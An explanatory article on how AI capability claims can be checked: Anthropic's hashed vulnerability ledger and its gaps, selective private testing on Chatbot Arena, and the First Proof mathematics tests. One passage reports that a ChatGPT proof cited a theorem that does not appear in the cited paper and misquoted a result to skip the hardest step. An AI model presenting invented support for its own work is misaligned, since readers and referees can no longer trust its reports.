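Each entry is a hash of a document about one finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document includes the project's name, the type and location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a hash of the demonstration attack. The public sees more of this information as the finding moves through the process:

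| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and a "date committed" |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to the hashed document |

Anthropic gives maintainers a disclosure window before it publishes details. Once the window has closed, a reader can download the document and check it against the SHA-3-512 hash in the ledger. The document has a fixed format, with fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so that a stray space can't change the hash. The contents Anthropic lists don't include a random value, which would make it harder to test guesses against the hash, but nobody is likely to guess the exact wording of a full technical report.

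The format partly deals with the problem of empty files. If Anthropic didn't know something when it computed the hash, or chose not to commit to it, the document records that field as blank. A reader who opens the document can therefore see how much Anthropic had committed to. If an outside firm later changes its severity rating, the ledger shows the new rating next to the sealed one.

Anthropic says it never removes a hash, and its edits leave traces, as they do in a clinical trial registry. It marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, learns that the flaw was already known, or edits the details. The edited version gets a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate if the flaw turns out to be the same as another of its own findings. It crosses out wrong advisory numbers and keeps wrong patch dates on the page as corrections.

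These rules work well for findings that Anthropic has revealed, which normally stay readable after a withdrawal. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public only ever sees the hash and the date. Readers can count these entries but can't tell which were false alarms and which were real flaws whose descriptions Anthropic rewrote.

### VulnCheck's audit and a silent summer

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, published the first detailed outside check in an article on 9 June. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article ends by inviting readers to try its products. However, Garrity based his criticisms mostly on public pages.

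Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found that the ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw in Anthropic's April announcement with a public CVE number (the standard identifier for software flaws). The omission was strange because this was one of the few findings Anthropic could discuss freely. The flaw was in the ledger by November.

Garrity also noted that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, although the dashboard counted 88 public advisories. The gap could be innocent, because the ledger names a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, and maintainers can publish an advisory before then.

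It is harder to explain why ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. Another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allowed a 14-day extension if maintainers were making progress, and longer ones in "extenuating circumstances". Anthropic also usually waited 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so those of a flaw patched on day 80 could stay secret until day 125. Garrity complained that these provisions made the real deadline hard to determine. Without the dates of the patches and extensions, outsiders couldn't tell which of the ten were late.

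He called the next 30 days "the real test" of whether Anthropic would keep to its policy. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported in September that Anthropic had not updated the ledger from its launch until about the end of August, when it added a large batch of findings. Therefore, none of the 168 could have opened on the ledger by its 90-day deadline, even with a 14-day extension. Some may have had longer extensions, and maintainers may have published others themselves.

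After this update, Garrity counted 2,736 entries, of which 202 were marked fixed and 245 (9%) withdrawn. Only two were marked as duplicates, apparently far too few. In its November update, Anthropic reported that many findings had turned out to be duplicates, and it stopped counting them. This made three of its totals lower than in October, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic explained the drop on the site, so readers know that the earlier totals were too high.

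Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to publish details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the deadlines are shorter because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The change should also let readers check ledger entries sooner, but Anthropic can still extend the deadlines.

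### Dates from the company's own records

When the ledger opened, Anthropic (2026) said the hashes would let it prove a finding's existence and commitment date without revealing the contents. According to its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic published the hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm validated the finding.

By November Anthropic had weakened its claims. It now warns on the dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash or first listed it. An entry therefore counts as a prior claim only from the day outsiders could see the hash.

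The gap in the summer matters because a hash posted after a fix is published doesn't prove that Anthropic found the flaw before the fix. Suppose Anthropic's records date a finding to 1 June, the maintainers publish a fix on 15 July, and the hash first appears on the ledger on 26 August. The hash proves that Anthropic had the report by 26 August, but by then anyone could have written one by studying the fix. The maintainers could give better evidence by confirming when they received Anthropic's report.

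In June Garrity found several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. He suggested that the maintainers or other researchers might have found these flaws first, as the security company AISLE did with a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. The dates matter for evaluating the model as well as for assigning credit. Carlini and colleagues argued that unknown flaws are a good test because the model can't have seen them in its training data, but this argument is weaker if a fix was already public when the model found the flaw.

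Replacing an entry creates a similar problem. In June the ledger listed a flaw in the publishing software Ghost as finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. In November it listed the same public advisory under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic may have merged duplicates or edited the report, and its rules allow both. But the identifier is part of the hashed document, so the two entries must have different hashes. If Anthropic made the second hash after the advisory came out, only the first could show that Anthropic had found the flaw before then.

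Anthropic also publishes a checksum, a hash of all the data behind the dashboard, with each dated version. Readers can use it to confirm that the figures on the page match the data file. Anthropic could still change both together, so the checksums would be more useful if independent witnesses saved each one when it was published. Anyone who saved the ledger in May can at least check whether all the hashes it listed then are still there.

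### A different denominator at every stage

The dashboard counts findings at several stages. This table compares the figures at its launch in May with those that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures also cover other Claude models.

| Findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
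| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A supporter of the project could correctly say that 94% of its findings were real (6,009 of 6,376), and a critic could correctly say that maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of them (629 of 37,966). The two percentages use different denominators.

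A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone had checked it. The number of candidates is the right starting point for asking how much work the models create for people. It leaves out runs that find nothing, so to judge how efficiently the models find flaws, readers would also need the number of runs and their cost, which Carlini and colleagues gave for OpenBSD.

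Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the reviewed ones may not be typical of the rest. The 6,009 also include flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic therefore calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact.

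The 5,087 reported findings only partly overlap with the 6,009 confirmed ones. Almost two-thirds of the reported findings went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had led to a report, and Anthropic says many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

In April, Carlini and colleagues promised to announce in advance any relaxation of their requirement for human review. The May dashboard said that all 1,129 reports sent to maintainers without outside review were sent "at their request". By November the label no longer included that phrase, and Anthropic gave maintainers' requests as only one reason for skipping outside review. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, because Anthropic's own staff may still have reviewed the reports. The share sent without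 outside review also fell, from 71% in May to 63% in November.

The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reported findings, but the rest may still be real and important. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the post that launched the dashboard, gives several reasons why patches were scarce in May: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others had so much work that they asked Anthropic to slow down. An acknowledgement is weaker evidence than a patch because it means only that the maintainers replied.

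The ledger itself counts fewer fixes. On 2 November it listed only 217 entries as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The count is probably lower because a patched flaw stays sealed until its disclosure window closes.

Anthropic decides which findings enter the ledger. It lists those it has reported or plans to report, so the 7,349 entries equal about 19% of the number of candidates. The 367 findings that outside firms rejected generally wouldn't qualify. Even if Anthropic eventually opened every entry, readers could not work out the models' error rate from the ledger and would have to rely on the dashboard's totals.

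This selection also affects the figures on severity. In May Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, but only 1,094 of those (69%) to be high or critical. In November the dashboard compared Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The firms agreed on 1,373 (96%) of the 1,430 that Claude rated high or critical.

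Claude's ratings may have improved, but the November comparison covers only findings on the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first. If a firm decides that a flaw Claude rated critical is minor, Anthropic has less reason to report it, and it is less likely to enter the ledger. The comparison would then leave out many of Claude's worst rating errors.

Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings, but the firms accepted only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%) and lowered most of the others to high. In April, Carlini and colleagues had used a similar overall figure, agreement on 89% of 198 reports, to suggest that Anthropic had found more than a thousand other critical flaws. In the November comparison, the firms rated 189 findings as critical, so a count of critical flaws based on Claude's ratings would have been about 60% too high.

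## Private test variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Anthropic decides which findings to put on its ledger, and outsiders can't see what it leaves out. An independent organisation that ran the tests itself could avoid this problem by publishing every result. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models, could do this because it calculates all the scores, but it lets developers test unreleased models in private. In 2025 researchers accused it of letting a few companies test many variants of a model and publish only the highest score.

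### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site opened in May 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

A model's share of wins would be a poor measure of its quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also produces rankings in sport. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

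P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If two models have equal ratings, each should win half of the votes between them. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64%, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models the same way. By the same formula, a model with a 10-point lead should win only about 51%. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so Arena's default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025.

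In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. Such versions differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details alone. However, correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order.

Sampling error matters more here. When a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its rating (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Two identical models will therefore usually get slightly different ratings.

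### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

To test an unreleased model, a developer gives Arena access to it, and voters see it under a codename. Once the model has enough votes, Arena privately tells the developer its rating. This helps developers choose between the several candidate versions they often have at the end of training. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had run more than 300 such tests by the time it had evaluated just over 400 public models.

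In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated how developers used private testing. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. In November 2024 they had asked the site's operators why one of Cohere's models was appearing in so few votes, and learned that some companies were privately testing multiple variants.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" combines data from several sources, covering about 2 million votes, 243 public models and 42 developers. Chatbot Arena removed private tests from the data it released, so the researchers also wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. In most of these 5,864 visits, the program asked the two models who they were. The site discards votes if a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not have affected the ratings.

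The program found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images, for a total of 43. Singh and colleagues could not identify the makers of 14 other models.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT, and two of the 27 models attributed to Meta had identified themselves only once each. But LMArena's operators did not dispute the figure of 27 in their published reply. The period included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, so the figures may understate how much other companies tested at busier times.

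Private testing gives developers data as well as scores, because they can collect the questions visitors ask their models. To test how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They tested each version on 500 difficult Arena questions, using another AI model as the judge. The 0% version beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the 70% version beat it 49.9% of the time. On a general knowledge test, the 70% version scored slightly lower than the 0% version (65.9% against 66.5%). A developer can therefore make its model better at Arena's questions without making it more knowledgeable.

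Access to this data was uneven, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and releases the one with the highest rating. If the rating errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 27 errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)^27, where Φ(x) is the chance that any one error is. The largest error then averages 2.0 standard errors, so the released variant's rating will be too high by about that much on average.

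| Variants tested | Average excess of the best rating, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the benefit of private testing comes from the first few variants, and going from 27 to 50 adds little. Singh and colleagues estimated the excess for 50 variants at 17.7 points after 3,000 votes, but their approximation is too high for so few variants.

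The excess is smaller if the variants' errors tend to go in the same direction. Yang and Chen (2026) studied this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, using benchmarks where every model answers the same questions. Related models often fail on the same questions, so testing 27 of them gives a developer about as many chances to get lucky as testing 5 to 19 unrelated models. On Arena, different variants get different questions and voters, so their errors are probably closer to independent.

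Cohere tried private testing on the real site in March 2025. It submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points between identical models about a quarter of the time.

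Cohere also submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so one variant was probably better at winning votes. But Singh and colleagues describe these figures as the "extreme ends" of the scores the two variants obtained, so the usual gap may have been smaller.

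### Finding a better model

If variants really differ in quality, a developer that tests several and releases the best gives users a better model. Singh and colleagues simulated this by drawing variants at random around an average rating of 1200 and generating votes for them. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than with one. In another simulation, a developer whose models were worse on average overtook a stronger rival because the rival could submit only one model.

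The size of the gain depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. In one of their examples, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best of 27 would then score about 42 points above the average variant. True differences account for about 91% of the variance in scores (20² out of 20² + 6.3²). On average, then, about 38 of the 42 points are real and 4 are luck, whereas all 13 points were luck when the variants were equally good.

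Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias. This makes sense if readers use the leaderboard to judge which company generally makes better models, since a company that tested only one variant had less chance of finding a good one. But only the 4 points of luck would mislead someone choosing a model to use. The other 38 points measure only how much better the model is at winning Arena votes, which may not make it better at the user's work.

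### Llama 4 and the version users didn't get

This defence of private testing fails if the public can't use the model that earned the score. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, and users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites TechCrunch's possible explanation that Meta had given the site a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

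The operators largely confirmed this in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). They said Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had been customised to appeal to human voters. They publicly released more than 2,000 of its contests and added the downloadable version to Chatbot Arena.

The rating may have been accurate for the experimental version, but it was poor evidence about the version that people could download. More votes would not have fixed this, because they would only have made the experimental version's rating more precise. Meta did put "Experimental" in the name, so attentive readers had some warning.

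According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that took second place. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not tell whether the published model was far better than the other variants or had been lucky. It is therefore unclear how much private testing contributed to the model's ranking.

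### The operators' replies

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's figures. Singh and colleagues resolved some of these objections in a new version of the paper, released on 13 May 2025.

| Disputed point | LMArena's objection | The paper's 13 May version |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models account for 8.8% | This leaves out models that anyone can download but that have more restrictive licences; with them, the share is 40.9% | Gives 8.9% for open-source models and 29.7% for the others, or 38.6% in total |
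| Private testing can add more than 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still says about 100 for 10 |
| Identical models got substantially different scores | The paper left out the margins of error, which overlap | Includes the margins |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Keeps the figure but names the test |

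The operators were right that the simulation could have produced almost any gain, depending on the assumed spread. Their estimate of 11 points is close to the 14 in the earlier table for 50 equally good variants. Most of the gap between 11 and 50 points arises because the operators estimated the effect of luck, while Singh and colleagues also counted real differences between variants. The operators saw those differences as a benefit, since a good benchmark "should help people find the best model".

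They also argued that the effect of luck soon disappears as new people vote on the released model. It disappears if the site counts only the new votes, but shrinks more slowly if the site also counts the old ones. Suppose the best of 27 equally good variants had 3,000 votes before release and gets 2,000 more afterwards. If the site pools all 5,000, the old votes make up 60% of the total, so about 8 of the original 13 points gained by luck remain.

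Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. The operators replied that they had published their policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many models as the site had capacity for. They also said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI.

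That comparison omits Meta, which had tested far more. The operators also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, perhaps because the laboratories didn't know they could run several. Both sides may therefore be partly right, since a rule can apply to everyone and still mainly benefit the companies that know about it.

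In an earlier reply, the operators said their policy of publishing a score only for the model that the developer released was designed to "prevent model providers from just reporting the highest score they received". The policy does prevent a company from releasing one variant and advertising another's score, provided the site checks that the released model is the one it tested. But Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and not disclose the rest. Fund companies do much the same with incubated funds.

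### Measurements on other leaderboards

A leaderboard can overstate the winner's score even if nobody hides anything, because the model in first place is more likely than most to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on 14 benchmarks, not including Arena. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score on that sample with its score on the full set. They estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

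On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 models scored too close together for the test to show which was best.

A test of the correction used half of a benchmark's tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score it again. The winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction deals only with luck among the models on the leaderboard, so it can't account for variants that a developer tested and never published.

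Yang and Chen asked how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its model's published lead stopped being statistically significant. They examined 394 leads between models from different developers that ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores from six benchmarks. Only three leads were significant even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. Under one set of cautious assumptions, the top model's lead would remain significant if its developer had tested up to eight variants, but not if it had tested 27.

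The number of hidden variants hardly matters for most neighbouring models, because the gap between their scores was already too small to show which was better. It matters more for larger leads, which readers would otherwise have good reason to trust.

### What Arena allows now

Arena still allows developers to test several variants in private. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each unreleased model gets its own anonymous label, and its test continues until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results in private and removes the model from the site. An earlier version from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had nearly the same rules.

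Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A company therefore can't withdraw a public model that is doing badly, but it can still abandon a weak variant before release.

If a developer releases a model after testing it privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the public version has enough new votes. In 2025 the operators promised a similar label, lasting until the model received 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that tested more than ten models at once. The current rule covers more models, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether the old votes still count towards the final score.

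Arena has also tightened its rules on early releases since the Llama 4 episode. A developer can get a preliminary score for a model available only on Arena if it publicly promises to release the model more widely within two weeks and confirms in writing that the version on Arena and the released version are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. The developer must keep the model available for at least 30 days.

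Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every variant's score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it now publishes a list of retired models, which they also asked for. Since July 2025 it has kept a public log of changes to its methods.

The policy does not require Arena or the developer to disclose how many variants they tested. Developers might test fewer models on the site if it published the scores of unfinished ones, but a count alone would reveal much less about their plans. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for this number and for a record showing that they chose the candidates before seeing any results. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 could allow for about two standard errors of luck in its initial score, or less if the variants really differed. Arena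 could work out the count from its own records, since it gives each private variant a separate label.

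## AI results in mathematics and the count of failed attempts

Arena could count every private variant because all its tests run on its own site. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, let entrants run their own tests in February 2026, so its organisers had no way to check how the entrants had reached their answers. By June the organisers were running the tests themselves.

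### Ten questions and one week

On 5 February eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, so an AI system shouldn't have been able to copy them. They posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them on 14 February.

The encrypted file bound the examiners to their answers, much as a published hash would, but entrants could still try a question fifty times and submit only the best attempt, or say nothing if every attempt failed. The rules barred human mathematical help, but several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and AI, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *First Proof Second Batch*, their report on the next round, that the organisers did not enforce any rules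 or grade the entries.

Some of the answers were also less secret than the examiners had thought. An archived copy of one examiner's website contained a sketch of the first proof, and somebody had already published a proof nearly identical to the ninth. When the organisers tried the questions on AI systems, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only the ninth and tenth were correct.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published all ten attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had "a high chance of being correct". After outside mathematicians examined the proofs, OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2, which left five.

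OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that some of the ten submissions were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand some proofs after expert feedback. The model was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so the entry combines the work of several versions.

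OpenAI disclosed the number of problems but not the number of attempts. Suppose a model can prove a certain theorem one time in five. Someone who runs it five times and always recognises a correct proof will find one 67% of the time. Picking that proof out of five attempts doesn't make it less correct, but a mathematician who asks the model once will succeed only 20% of the time, and one who asks five times but can't recognise a correct proof may pick the wrong attempt.

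The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had not kept clear transcripts, which makes the number of attempts hard to reconstruct. The researchers had since found a way to get similar results without human help, but had tested it on only one proof. OpenAI admitted that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation, and said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous evaluation with the organisers.

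### The organisers run the second test

For the second batch, entrants had to hand over their systems. Three of the four were harnesses, which are programs that call an AI model many times and check its work. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each system on a fresh rented computer. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help.

Entrants agreed beforehand that First Proof could publish their code, answers and logs, so none of them could withdraw after a bad result. A harness could still make many attempts at a problem, but it had to choose the best one itself, and the bill included the failed attempts.

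Thirty expert referees graded the answers, with two or three reading each one. Each answer carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to conceal which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If a referee was unsure whether an error was minor, the test was whether they would trust another expert to fix it without checking the correction.

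| System | Main AI model | Answers that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, but no single system solved all seven. A headline of "AI solves seven out of ten" would therefore reflect the best result from four systems on each problem. The referees graded 39 answers and passed 17 (44%).

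ProofCouncil could not answer problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, which left 39 answers instead of 40. Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem, but they left the entry blank. ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, so the limit of one run was not applied in every case. The Princeton team also reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its harness's calls to the model. Because the organisers published these details, readers can decide whether to count ProofCouncil's score as six out of ten or six out of nine.

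The answers also show why entrants shouldn't grade their own work. ChatGPT's proof for problem 4 relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who set the problem. Guth's paper did not contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. In problem 5, ChatGPT misquoted a result and so skipped the hardest step, an error that a non-expert would struggle to find.

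Before the test, the people who set the problems also wrote down how difficult they thought each one was. This makes it harder to claim afterwards that any problem an AI system solved must have been easy. Problem 7 had taken its authors a few hours, and all four systems solved it. But problem 6 had taken four or five months, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which Guth had solved in about two weeks of part-time work.

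### Missing companies and pre-tested problems

The strict rules kept out some of the strongest systems. Entrants could use only publicly available models, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). OpenAI was the only large company to enter. Anthropic donated money to the project but did not submit a model, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

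The rule against unreleased models makes sense given the organisers' aim, which was to tell mathematicians what the tools available to them could do. But it makes the scores a poor guide to the best AI of the time, since the companies' internal systems had done far better than public ones in February. Readers also can't treat a company's absence as a bad sign, as Grossman's buyers would treat an unlabelled box, because the company's best model may have been unreleased and therefore ineligible.

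The choice of problems made the test harder. In April the people who wrote the candidate problems had tried them on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers later used. This screening was meant to exclude problems that a model could answer with a standard method or by finding a similar proof. Because several models had already failed all ten problems, a score of five out of ten does not show that AI can solve half of all such research problems.

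This selection could also distort comparisons between systems. Princeton's harness was based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed all ten problems in the pre-test. The other three systems used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not used in the pre-test because OpenAI would have stored the unpublished problems. However, the organisers discarded only two candidate problems at this stage, so the pre-test probably did not lower the scores by much.

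### Nine out of ten in October

The third batch followed in October, with ten new problems and five systems. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems for $1,888, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used without a harness, had solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none.

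First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that Anthropic took part this time with Siege, a harness running on Claude Opus 5.5. Siege left some problems unanswered, which was sensible because a new rule in October deducted marks for wrong answers. In June a rejected proof had counted the same as a blank, so there was no penalty for submitting a bad one.

The referees also scored correctness, writing and citations separately, and judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately. In June, three systems had solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof, and two of them did not cite the paper it came from.

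According to the announcement, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This implies that ProofCouncil scored seven in that batch, although only six of its answers passed in the June report. First Proof may have counted the answer lost to the technical fault, and without it the gain would be three. The two batches also differed in their problems, scoring and maximum length of the human proofs, which rose from eight pages to twelve. With only ten problems, luck alone could easily change a score by two.

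### Ten proofs and an unknown number of failures

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to publish solutions to problems that no human had solved. On 1 August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection of ten results". They included new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and a proof of the existence of non-sofic groups, which mathematicians had long sought. An internal version of Astra found the arguments.

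All ten results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The word "sorry" marks an unproved step in Lean, and Quartz (2026) reported that it appeared in none of the ten proofs. But OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model had tried. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

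The missing count of failed attempts gives no reason to doubt the ten theorems, because a false statement has practically no chance of passing the computer's check, even after thousands of attempts. Predicting coin tosses is different, since someone who keeps guessing will eventually call five tosses correctly by luck.

Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but this is usually far easier than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's later results has a 199-page paper, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function it concerns.

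Judging how well the model would do on a new problem requires knowing how many problems it failed to solve. Ten successes would be a success rate of 100% if it had tried ten problems, but 2% if it had tried 500. A mathematician's blog repeated a rumour that the real number was about 500, and theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted it on the social network Mastodon and calculated the 2% rate. This is hearsay, but without a figure from OpenAI, readers had no better estimate.

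The reported cost also leaves out the problems on which the model failed. According to OpenAI, the computing needed to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices, or $200 per solution. (Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost of each one.) If the rumour were true and failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI would have used $100,000 worth of computing, or $10,000 per solution. A mathematician with a small research budget would need to know whether the cost per solution was closer to $200 or $10,000.

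### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI published the missing count of attempted problems with its next large release, on 6 October. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the statistics on attempted problems as part of an effort to be more transparent.

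The model therefore produced a publishable result for about 9.3% of the problems, but some of these results were partial. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions amount to about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those attempted.

| | August | October |
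|---|---|---|
| Problems with published results | 10 | 372 |
| Problems attempted | Not disclosed | About 4,000 |
| Success rate | Unknown | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |
| Results with complete Lean proofs | All | 42% by 10 October |
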